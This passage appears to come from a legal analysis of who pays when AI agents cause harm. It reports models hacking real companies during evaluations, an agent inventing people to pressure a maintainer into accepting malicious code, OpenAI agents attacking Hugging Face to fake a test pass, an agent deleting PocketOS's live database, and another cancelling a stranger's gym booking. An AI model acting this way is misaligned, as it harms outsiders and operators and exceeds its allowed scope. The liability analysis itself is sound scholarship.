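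### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic ended its July account by saying that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The sentence is about repairs rather than who caused the harm, and "as if" makes sole responsibility a supposition. It is therefore not a confession, though a victim's lawyer would like to read it as one. Anthropic links this approach to a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering practice in which a team reconstructs a failure without assigning fault, so that people will speak freely about their own mistakes.

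In that sentence, Anthropic does not admit anything a claimant would have to prove in negligence. It does not identify a duty it owed to the three organizations or a precaution that a careful company would have taken. A court would divide the fault based on the evidence, and would not reduce Irregular's share because of what Anthropic, its customer, said publicly.

American courts also generally don't let a claimant use later repairs to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise put off repairs for fear of being sued. This rule would mostly protect Anthropic's new monitoring and its new rules for evaluators. But a claimant can still use a later repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it, and many courts don't extend the rule to a company's findings about what went wrong. The greater legal risk for Anthropic therefore comes from the factual passages about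 the misunderstanding with its partner, the checks that both could have made and the single layer of defense.

### Meta's statement and Irregular's account

Meta responded differently on August 5. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a test that also involved Irregular. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had changed the victim's internal systems, according to one person familiar with the matter. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses", in a statement that Willison reproduced. The word "independent" may matter legally, because companies are not usually liable for the carelessness of independent contractors.

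In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She asked who at Meta could approve a test with reduced safeguards, and whether Meta's own staff had watched this one as it ran. Both questions are about Meta's conduct, so Meta would still have to answer them even if its statement about Irregular were entirely true.

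Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts part of the blame. Irregular's engineers chose the fictional name, and their background check missed the real domain, which was not widely known. The paper states that internet access was "unintentionally made available" but does not identify who made it available. Irregular plans to document each test's setup with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". That wording fits Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding better than Meta's description of a mistake by Irregular alone. Press reports have sometimes missed that distinction. For example, Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* attributed the misconfiguration in Anthropic's case to Irregular.

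Irregular also points to mitigating circumstances. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The company with the matching name lacked several common security practices, so most leading models could easily break into it. The short deadlines could count against the laboratories if the laboratories insisted on them. The rarity of the incidents only partly excuses Irregular, because a company that runs tests on this scale should expect rare events.

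The accounts also differ on how widespread the problem was. Irregular writes that it came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three original incidents. A court would want to know which is right, because one unlucky name is a minor mistake, while an open connection behind several tests suggests that nobody was checking the connections.

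### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside a British government department. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

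AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It never told the agents to keep away from real people. It also misconfigured some prompts by mistake, which led the agent to believe wrongly that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security systems detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

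Whether this was careless is debatable. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says, "You just don't test without monitoring." According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time. Following common practice is some evidence of care, but courts can find that a whole industry has been careless.

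AISI has made that defense harder to make. It admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". A claimant could cite this as the standard AISI should have met in July. There had also been a public warning by then, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, four days before AISI's agents first misbehaved.

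A negligence claim would still fail if nobody suffered damage. If the maintainer had approved the code and it had spread, people in England could have sued the government, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets them bring most tort claims against it much as they would against a private employer. A victim who sued in the United States would first have to overcome the immunity American courts give foreign states.

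### Who was the operator?

AISI was the operator in its test, which is the easiest of these incidents to classify. It chose the challenge, ran the agents on its own research systems and opened the connection, while Anthropic supplied the model.

Anthropic could still be liable as a developer if it knew of a danger and kept it from the people running its model. It halted its own hacking tests on July 23 and had identified three break-ins by the next day, one of them by Mythos 5. AISI's agents started misbehaving on July 25. If Anthropic had not warned AISI by then, AISI could argue that Anthropic should share any loss. Anthropic could answer that AISI was testing the model because nobody knew what it would do, and that it had only a few hours to understand the findings and pass them on.

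The operator is harder to identify in the Irregular tests. Anthropic wrote the prompts, kept the transcripts, and describes the tests as evaluations it regularly runs before a release. Irregular built the environment, and its setup gave the agents their access, whether or not Irregular intended this. Anthropic is probably best seen as the operator, with Irregular sharing that role with respect to the agents' access.

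In Meta's case, the operator may have been Irregular instead. Irregular writes that it routinely runs evaluations, and OpenAI, whose models had a similar incident, describes Irregular as "running" those tests. If Irregular also ran Muse Spark 1.1, gave it the task and left the connection open, Irregular was the operator, and Meta was the developer and the paying customer. Neither Meta nor Irregular has published enough to settle this.

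If the law presumed the operator responsible, the company classified as the operator would pay the victim first, so laboratories would have a reason to draft contracts under which the evaluator always "runs" the test. A legislature could prevent that by basing the classification on who actually had control, or by treating everyone who shared control as an operator. Under the second rule, the victim could sue any of them, and they could argue over their shares later.

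### When a company answers for its contractor

Companies are vicariously liable for their employees, but in both England and the United States they are generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence merely because they hired the contractor. The contractor decides how to do the job, and can insure against mistakes and include the cost in its price. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank was not vicariously liable for sexual assaults allegedly committed by a doctor it had paid to examine job applicants. The doctor was in business on his own account, and the bank was one of his clients.

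Irregular also looks like an independent contractor, because it has its own engineers, builds its own environments and works for several competing laboratories. If a victim of the Muse Spark break-in could prove only that Irregular carelessly left the connection open, then under the general rule the victim could recover damages from Irregular but not from Meta.

Courts make an exception for dangerous work. American courts may hold the hirer liable when a job poses a special risk to others unless someone takes particular precautions, and the contractor fails to take them, as in demolition beside a busy street. A test that has a capable model hack with its safeguards off seems to fit, since the danger is obvious and safety depends on containment. But traditional statements of the American rule refer to physical harm, and a court might not count stolen data. The exception is narrower in England,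 where the Court of Appeal confined it in *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008) to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. It would probably not cover a hacking test in a properly sealed environment, because such a test is fairly safe.

The other exception is the non-delegable duty, which the California Supreme Court applied to car brakes in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). A driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. Although she had no reason to suspect a problem, the court held her liable for the collision because she could not pass her duty to keep the brakes in working order to the mechanic.

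No court has yet said that containing an AI agent is a duty of this kind. The argument for treating it as one is that the laboratory can choose the evaluator and inspect its work, while strangers can do neither. This closely resembles the argument about brakes, but the car owner's duty rested on a safety statute, and legislatures have not written a comparable rule for hacking tests. A judge might reasonably leave such a large step to legislatures.

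The victim's strongest claim against the lab is for the lab's own negligence, because that claim needs no exception to the rule that companies aren't liable for their contractors' negligence. A company must take reasonable care in choosing a contractor, in explaining what the job requires and in supervising whatever it keeps under its own control. Carelessness in choosing Irregular would be hard to show, since several of the world's best-resourced AI companies had chosen it. Poor supervision is a much better argument, at least against Anthropic, which by its own account generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. Anthropic also wrote the prompt that gave Claude false information.

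If the laboratory is liable only because of an exception to the contractor rule, it can usually pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the evaluator that made the mistake. If the laboratory was also careless, it has to bear part of the loss itself.

### Dividing a loss of $1,000,000

Suppose a laboratory hires an evaluator, and the agent under test escapes through an open connection and does $1,000,000 of damage to a company with weak passwords. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the laboratory, 40% on the evaluator and 10% on the victim. These percentages are invented and are not an estimate for Anthropic, Meta or Irregular. Juries do divide fault by percentage, as one did in a case over a fatal Tesla crash.

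The victim bears its own 10%, or $100,000, which leaves an award of $900,000. Under several liability, the laboratory owes $500,000 and the evaluator $400,000, and the victim has to collect from each. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full $900,000 from the laboratory, which then claims $400,000 from the evaluator in contribution. An expert quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* compares such claims to a shop's claim against a manufacturer after a customer sues the shop over a faulty product.

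As long as everyone can pay, both rules lead to the same final payments. But suppose the evaluator is a small company that can pay only $100,000. Under several liability, the victim gets $500,000 from the laboratory and $100,000 from the evaluator, and loses the remaining $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim still receives $900,000. The laboratory covers the missing $300,000 and pays $800,000 in total, although the jury assigned it only half of the fault.

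One compromise between the two is the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law for American states. It would spread the missing $300,000 over the remaining parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The laboratory, with 50 percent of the fault, would pay another $250,000, and the victim, with 10 percent, would absorb $50,000. The victim would then collect $850,000 in total.

An indemnity clause changes who finally bears the loss, but only as far as the company that gave it can pay. If the evaluator has promised to cover all of the laboratory's liability, the victim can still collect $900,000 from the laboratory, which then recovers the whole sum from the evaluator. If the evaluator has only $100,000, the laboratory gets back $100,000, the same as it would without the clause. A large laboratory that wants a small evaluator's indemnity to protect it has reason to ask for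 the evaluator's insurance policy. The laboratory can instead indemnify the evaluator, and a startup evaluator with enough bargaining power might insist on that before agreeing to run dangerous models.

| Rule and circumstances | Victim collects | Laboratory finally bears | Evaluator finally bears | Victim finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, everyone can pay | $900,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
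| Joint and several liability, everyone can pay | $900,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Several liability, evaluator has $100,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability, evaluator has $100,000 | $900,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability, evaluator indemnifies laboratory and can pay | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
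| Joint and several liability, evaluator indemnifies laboratory but has $100,000 | $900,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability, laboratory indemnifies evaluator and can pay | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Real indemnity clauses are seldom this simple. Many cap the amount, sometimes at the fees paid under the contract, which for a few days of testing could be far less than the damage. Some exclude losses caused by the protected party's own negligence, and California courts generally expect clear wording before they let a company shift the cost of its own active negligence to someone else. If a laboratory had written a false prompt, its indemnity might not cover its own half of the fault.

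California also mixes the two liability rules. Under Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as repair costs and lost business, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as emotional distress and injury to reputation. A hacked company's losses would be almost entirely economic, so the laboratory would usually face joint and several liability, the harsher rule.

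The split matters more when the injured party is a person. Suppose $200,000 of the $1,000,000 were for distress and the evaluator could pay nothing. After the 10% reduction, the laboratory would owe all $720,000 of the economic award but only its own $100,000 share of the distress award, so the victim would collect $820,000. But in *Srithong v. Total Investment Co.* (1994), a California appeal court held that a defendant with a non-delegable duty can't use Proposition 51 to avoid paying its contractor's share. If containing an agent were such a duty, the laboratory would owe the full $900,000.

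### Evidence that would move the percentages

Control probably matters most. A jury would want to know who could open or close the connection, who could stop a run, and who decided to turn off the safeguards. If only Irregular could change the network settings, its share of the blame would rise. If Anthropic's engineers could see the settings and had approved them, some of that share would move to Anthropic. In her letter, Blunt Rochester asks Meta for this kind of detail, including the approval process for reduced safeguards and a time-stamped account of the incident.

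The shares of blame could shift almost as much depending on what each side knew and when. Irregular knew how its environment worked, but had less reason to know that Mythos 5 would ignore signs that it was attacking real people. Anthropic had reported reckless behaviour in earlier models, but its checks before release did not show that the problem was this severe. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replays of the AISI incident, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. A laboratory that learns this about a model and then gives it to an evaluator without disclosing the problem should expect a larger share of the blame.

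The easier a precaution was to take, the worse it looks to have skipped it. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort, and checking whether a machine can reach the internet takes minutes. Live monitoring takes more work, but Anthropic built monitors within weeks of the incidents and reports that they reliably catch this behavior. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. That is useful for customers to hear, but it could hurt Irregular before a jury. The same test applies to the victim, since a strong password is also easy to set. But the security company hit through PyPI was running a scanner meant to open suspicious packages, so a jury might blame it for little beyond leaving useful credentials within reach.

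The contract between Anthropic and Irregular could settle what the "misunderstanding" was. If the specification required a sealed environment, Irregular failed to deliver one. If it allowed internet access, which Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need, the mistake was in Anthropic's prompt. If it didn't address internet access, both were careless in running a hacking test without agreeing on it. The contract may also show who had promised to check whether the environment was connected.

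All of this depends on logs, and the likely defendants hold most of them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party behind such an incident may have the main record of it but no reason to look until something else prompts a search. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI attack and agreed to give the evaluator METR wide access to the others. A victim that sued could ask the court to order Anthropic to hand over the remaining transcripts and Irregular to hand over its network logs. The victim's own records might show whether the agent guessed a weak password or needed no password.

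## When a customer's own agent does the damage: the PocketOS database and an Australian gym booking

PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, lost its live database to an agent it was running itself. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was therefore both the operator and the injured party, unlike the companies hacked in the tests of 2026, which had not chosen the agents that attacked them.

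### What happened

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on April 25, 2026, the day after the deletion. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. In nine seconds, this deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

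That Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

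On Sunday Crane reached Cooper, whose team restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disruption and repair work. Railway's slow response caused part of that loss, since a half-hour recovery on Friday would have spared the rental firms most of Saturday's trouble.

### What each company controlled

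PocketOS controlled its written rules and the key. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting cloud storage isn't a git command, though the rule's purpose was clear enough. Crane himself calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". The key mattered more than the rules. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, then left it in a file the agent could read.

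Crane says PocketOS had no idea the key could also delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to restrict a key. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower keys existed, including one limited to a single project and environment, but that this key covered the entire account. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the options Abdelwahab lists, apart from a login system for outside apps, limit where a key works but not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the key for its live website's domains, a key limited to the live environment might still have deleted the live database.

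Cursor controlled whether its agent had to ask a person before running a command. Its documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy a live system. He also cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. That would help PocketOS show that Cursor knew its restraints could fail. But Cursor's *Terms of Service* describe an optional feature that runs code without manual review, and Crane's post doesn't mention whether PocketOS had switched it on. Cursor would need to explain why the command ran, unless PocketOS had given up the confirmation step itself by using that feature.

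The decision to delete came from Anthropic's model. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this as a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns and may apologize to please the user, so the command logs would be better evidence. Even a sincere confession would prove little about Anthropic, because PocketOS would have to identify something Anthropic should have done differently in training or testing the model, and one bad guess doesn't show what that was.

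The case against Railway, which controlled the deletion command and the backups, is the strongest of the three. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older route, meant for commands from other programs, that deleted the volume immediately. Railway had already decided the precaution was worth having and built it, but hadn't applied it everywhere. It extended the precaution to the older route within days of the incident.

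The argument over the backups is more even between Railway and PocketOS. Railway's *Backups* page describes a feature for recovering everything stored in a volume, which sounds like protection against this kind of accident. But Crane quotes another line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS could have read that and kept its own copy elsewhere. Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite, and Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

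### When the operator is the victim

A presumption that the operator is responsible helps a stranger whose systems an agent has broken into. It doesn't help PocketOS, which was both the operator and the injured party. PocketOS bears its own loss unless it can pass some of it to Cursor, Railway or Anthropic.

A presumption could even make that harder. If the law treated the agent's act as PocketOS's own, Railway could argue that PocketOS had deleted its own database with its own valid key. Cooper came close to this argument in his statement to ABC News, when he blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been given a key with full permissions. A legislature could avoid this result by limiting the presumption to claims by outsiders. PocketOS's claim would then depend on ordinary comparative fault.

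The rental firms had no say over the agent, but they had contracts with PocketOS and would naturally seek compensation from it first. Under a presumption, PocketOS might have to compensate all of them and then seek reimbursement from its suppliers. A small company in the middle of the chain can owe its customers far more than its suppliers owe it.

### Terms that cap or exclude the claim

Cursor's September 2026 terms limit its total liability to $100 or the customer's last six months of fees, whichever is greater, so a customer paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. The terms also exclude lost profits, and anyone who turns on automatic execution accepts "all risks", expressly including data loss. The wording may have been different in April, but *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor was already putting the risks of its AI's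 suggestions on users in June 2025. Companies that negotiated their own agreement may have better terms.

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups, excludes liability for losing or recovering data, and caps Railway's other liability at twelve months of fees. If Railway fails to keep reasonable security safeguards and doesn't correct the problem, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. PocketOS may instead have been covered by the ordinary *Terms of Service*, which also cap damages and make customers responsible for their credentials. Those terms require arbitration, so a claim under them might never produce a public ruling.

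The enterprise agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence. California courts would probably require something similar anyway, because the state's Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a contract generally can't release a party from liability for its future gross negligence. But gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. Although leaving a 48-hour delay off one route was a serious oversight, a company that kept offsite copies and restored everything from them would still have a good defense against that charge.

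### Purely financial loss

PocketOS might try to avoid the contracts by suing in negligence, but the caps are written to cover negligence too. Many US states also have an economic loss rule, which restricts negligence claims for purely financial losses. A version of this rule defeated claims by businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak. Between companies that have a contract with each other, courts justify the rule differently, reasoning that the parties could have bargained over the risk and that negligence law shouldn't rewrite their deal.

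Cursor's current terms choose Texas law. In a well-known Texas case, *Southwestern Bell v. DeLanney* (1991), a telephone company left a customer's advertisement out of the Yellow Pages. The customer won a negligence claim at trial, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed the judgment because he had lost only what the contract promised him. Cursor could describe PocketOS's claim in the same way, as a complaint that a coding tool did its job badly.

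PocketOS would answer that the database it lost was property. Courts have not settled whether data counts as property. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeal court held that a company had suffered no "direct physical loss" when an operator's error wiped out its database. That dispute was about the wording of an insurance policy, so a court hearing a negligence claim could decide otherwise. PocketOS's argument is weaker now that it has the data back.

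A fraud claim is one way around the rule. In *Formosa Plastics v. Presidio Engineers* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court let a contractor recover purely financial losses from a company that had tricked it into signing a contract. Crane accuses Cursor of advertising safety it didn't deliver. But saying that guardrails "can stop" a dangerous command isn't a promise that they will, and PocketOS would also have to prove that Cursor knew its statements were false or made them recklessly.

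The rental firms never agreed to Cursor's or Railway's caps, so the caps wouldn't limit their claims against those companies. They would still face the economic loss rule. California made an exception in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979) for an airport restaurant that lost business when a contractor hired by its landlord finished renovations late. The contractor was working on the restaurant's premises and knew a delay would hurt it. Railway probably had no idea which car rental firms depended on PocketOS, and courts have since read the exception narrowly.

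Crane wrote on April 25 that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. A day later he was praising Cooper, and the two companies began discussing improvements to Railway's tools. Press reports from that week mention no refund, compensation or lawsuit, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS got its data back, which was probably worth much more to it than anything it could have recovered under the contracts.

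### The Australian gym booking

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his AI assistant to book morning gym classes. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* identifies the assistant as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running Anthropic's Claude. It found a flaw that let it book classes far beyond the gym's normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and according to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild*, he then asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed the person in first place while testing what it could do.

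Information Age reports that Andrew moved up one place. He told the agent to put the other person back, but it couldn't. According to Men's Fitness, the displaced member would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue. The booking software apparently checked whether a user had permission to make a reservation, but not to cancel one. ABC did not name the gym or the software's supplier.

Unlike PocketOS, Andrew lost nothing. The person harmed was another gym member, who had no contract with him or the agent's makers. Andrew was in the operator's position, although he is a private individual. He hadn't approved the cancellation, and presumably neither had the gym or the member.

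Andrew was arguably careless. He could move to the top of the waiting list only if the people above him moved down or dropped out, and when he asked, he already knew that the agent had just found a way past one of the gym's limits. In his favor, he asked whether the move was possible, the agent made it instead of answering, and he then tried to undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, responded by advising people to keep agents to "low-risk, non-sensitive tasks". Booking a gym class sounds like such a task, but the agency also recommends that a person review and approve what an agent does, particularly when it may affect other users, and Andrew's agent acted before he could do so.

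A claim against the agent's makers seems hard to win. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had warned in February that it was "simply not done yet" and was meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). The gym member never saw that warning and shouldn't be bound by it. The warning shows that Steinberger knew the tool was risky when he let the public use it. But he didn't choose the task or run the agent, and the member would have to show what a careful open-source developer would have done instead. A claim against Anthropic would face much the same difficulty.

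The member would naturally complain to the gym first, because it chose the booking software and can restore the member's position at almost no cost. Australian consumer law requires businesses to provide services with due care and skill, and a gym can't exclude that guarantee in its membership terms, so the member wouldn't face the kind of cap that PocketOS does. The gym could then try to recover any cost from the software supplier, which made a basic error by leaving out a permission check, and from Andrew, if he had broken the booking rules. The sums would be tiny because the member lost only a place in a queue, but they could be much larger if an agent did the same to a waiting list for surgery.

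That order of payment seems right for the gym, but a presumption against operators would also let the member claim directly against Andrew. The member would first have to find out that an agent had cancelled the reservation and whose agent it was, and would probably need the gym's records for both.

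## The bus driver who disobeyed orders: employers' liability as a model for AI agents

Long before AI, courts had to deal with workers who used forbidden means to pursue a legitimate end. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the path of a rival's bus to obstruct it, and caused an accident. His employer had given its drivers a card that strictly forbade them to race other buses or get in their way. The owner of the rival bus sued the company, which cited the card in its defence.

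The trial judge, Baron Martin, told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted for its purposes, but not if he had acted for his own. The jury found for the rival, and most of the appeal judges agreed. The driver's job was to run a bus in competition with others, and he had done that job in a forbidden way. Mr Justice Willes thought the law would be futile if an employer could escape liability by giving its staff secret instructions. He added that a victim had practically no remedy against the driver.

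Mr Justice Blackburn illustrated the limit of the rule with a footman, a servant who attends a coach but doesn't drive it. If a footman took the reins and caused damage, his master would not be liable, even if the footman thought he was helping, because driving was no part of his job. An employer was liable only if the employee meant to help him and the act was part of the work the employee was there to do.

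An employee's personal errand falls outside the rule for a different reason. In 1834 Baron Parke heard the case of a cart driver who had detoured to visit a friend and knocked down a pedestrian. He said the master would be liable if the driver was on his master's business, even against implied commands, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own", and lawyers still call such an errand a frolic.

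### The modern American test

The American version of the rule is section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that US courts often follow although it isn't legislation. It makes an employer liable for a tort that its employee commits within the scope of employment (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). That scope covers assigned work and any other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes only an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. This favors victims, because an intention to serve even one of those purposes is enough. A driver who enjoys annoying a rival but also wants to protect his employer's fares is still within the scope of his job.

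The Maine Supreme Judicial Court applied this doctrine in *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024). It quoted the Restatement's official comments, under which disregarding instructions does not by itself take an employee outside the scope of employment. It also quoted examples set in a fast-food restaurant. The restaurant is liable if a junior manager whose job includes handling complaints slams his fist into a stack of trays and one injures the customer, but not if he instead follows the customer into the parking lot and attacks him.

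The case concerned a McDonald's worker who shouted a racial slur at two customers after they left his drive-through window. The court held that the restaurant's owner was not vicariously liable. The owner had a zero-tolerance policy on discrimination, trained its staff on it, had received no earlier complaints about the man and fired him within a week.

The policy helped the restaurant because it was evidence that a racial slur served none of the restaurant's purposes. The bus company's card could not show the same about holding up a competitor, since that plainly helped the company's business whatever was written on the card.

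### An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task

The case of the retailer's agent, which took the haulier's prices to finish its report, is close to the bus driver's. The retailer had assigned the report, and the agent used the stolen password to fill the gaps in it. The instruction to use only the company's own files is equivalent to the driver's card. If a human clerk had done this, section 7.07 would probably make the retailer pay the haulier, and the retailer could not avoid liability by showing that it had given the instruction.

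The retailer could reply that its instruction defined the job, which would make the agent more like the footman. In *Plumb v Cobden Flour Mills* (1914), Lord Dunedin distinguished prohibitions that limit what an employee's job is from those that only govern how to do it. "Use the company's own files" looks like the second kind, because the job was to compile delivery prices. The footman would be a better comparison if the retailer had deployed the agent only to sort incoming mail and it had compiled a report on prices without being asked.

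In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) suggest judging an AI agent's scope of employment by its system prompt, the standing instructions its operator gives it. In their view, a broad prompt can define a broad scope, covering everything the agent does to carry out those instructions. This would give operators a reason to write narrow prompts, but a narrow prompt would be weak evidence of a narrow job if the operator also gave the agent a company credit card and an open internet connection.

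The retailer also argues that a break-in is too extreme to count as work. Two factors in the older Restatement (Second) would favor the retailer: whether the act was seriously criminal and how far it departed from the normal method. The haulier has the better case on two others, whether the employer supplied the means and whether it had reason to expect the act, at least after the public disclosures of July 2026. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court added that an employee's wish to serve the employer doesn't settle the matter if the conduct is extreme and remote enough from the employer's interests. Copying price lists for a report on prices may be extreme, but it isn't remote from the retailer's interests.

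Some evidence suggests that agents tend to err as the bus driver did. Gervais and Nay put an agent through 50 trials, injecting up to four kinds of failure into its working environment. It changed tools, switched programming languages and sometimes gave up, but it never replaced its objective. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times. They invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, though nobody had told them to bluff. These short, artificial tasks can't show how often an agent would drift during weeks of real work, but they suggest that an operator should expect an agent to keep looking for ways round an obstacle, including ways the operator wouldn't like.

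### An agent that pursues something else

Suppose the agent, once inside the haulier's server, also uses it to mine cryptocurrency for an account that nobody at the retailer knows about. The mining does not help with the report. If a clerk did the same, it would count as a frolic, and the retailer would not be vicariously liable, although it might still be liable for its own carelessness in leaving the connection open.

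On a literal reading of section 7.07, the retailer would avoid liability in the agent's case too, but the reason for the exception fits software badly. According to the official comments, an employer can't effectively control intentional misconduct that is distinct from the assigned work, and such misconduct may have as much to do with the rest of the employee's life as with the job. The cart driver, for example, had a friend to visit. An agent has no life outside the job, because everything it does happens while the operator is running it.

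The agent's strange aim may have come from the developer's training, from an instruction an outsider planted on a web page the agent read, or from the operator's bad configuration. Whoever was responsible should perhaps bear the loss in the end. But none of these explanations is a strong reason to leave the haulier unpaid in the meantime, especially as the haulier can't tell which is true.

The exception would also reward the wrong operators, because a company whose agent did something bizarre might escape liability by calling it a frolic, while a company whose agent pursued its task too eagerly would pay. If a legislature turned the employer's rule into a presumption against operators, it could drop the exception for software or limit it to cases where the operator proves that an outsider had taken control. The burden of proof matters because employees can testify about what they were trying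 to do, whereas an agent's purpose has to be inferred from its logs, which the operator usually holds.

Some agents will fall between the bus driver, who disobeyed orders while doing his employer's work, and an employee on a frolic, who acts for his own purposes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to help themselves pass a test OpenAI had set, but a faked pass was useless to OpenAI.

### Software is not a legal person

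The main objection to the comparison is that vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is a legal person, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepted for English law. American agency law raises the same difficulty, because the American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, one of whom consents to act for the other. Software is not a legal person and can't give legal consent.

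Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, show how this could leave a victim with nobody to sue. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the programs, because the law treats them as property. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction. Copyright law has its own form of vicarious liability, but it requires the right and ability to supervise the copying, which the user may not have had. Each human involved can then cite the system's autonomy as a defense.

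The second part of the objection concerns fault. Even if a court overlooked the word "person", it would still need to find that the agent committed a tort. A clerk who breaks into a server commits one because he means to get in. For an agent, the court would have to decide that a program can intend something or be careless. If the program can do neither, it has committed no tort, and there is no liability to transfer to the retailer.

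The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doesn't think this leaves a gap in the law. According to the law firm Freshfields, it reasons that AI systems can't be liable, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies, and existing English law can generally allocate it among them.

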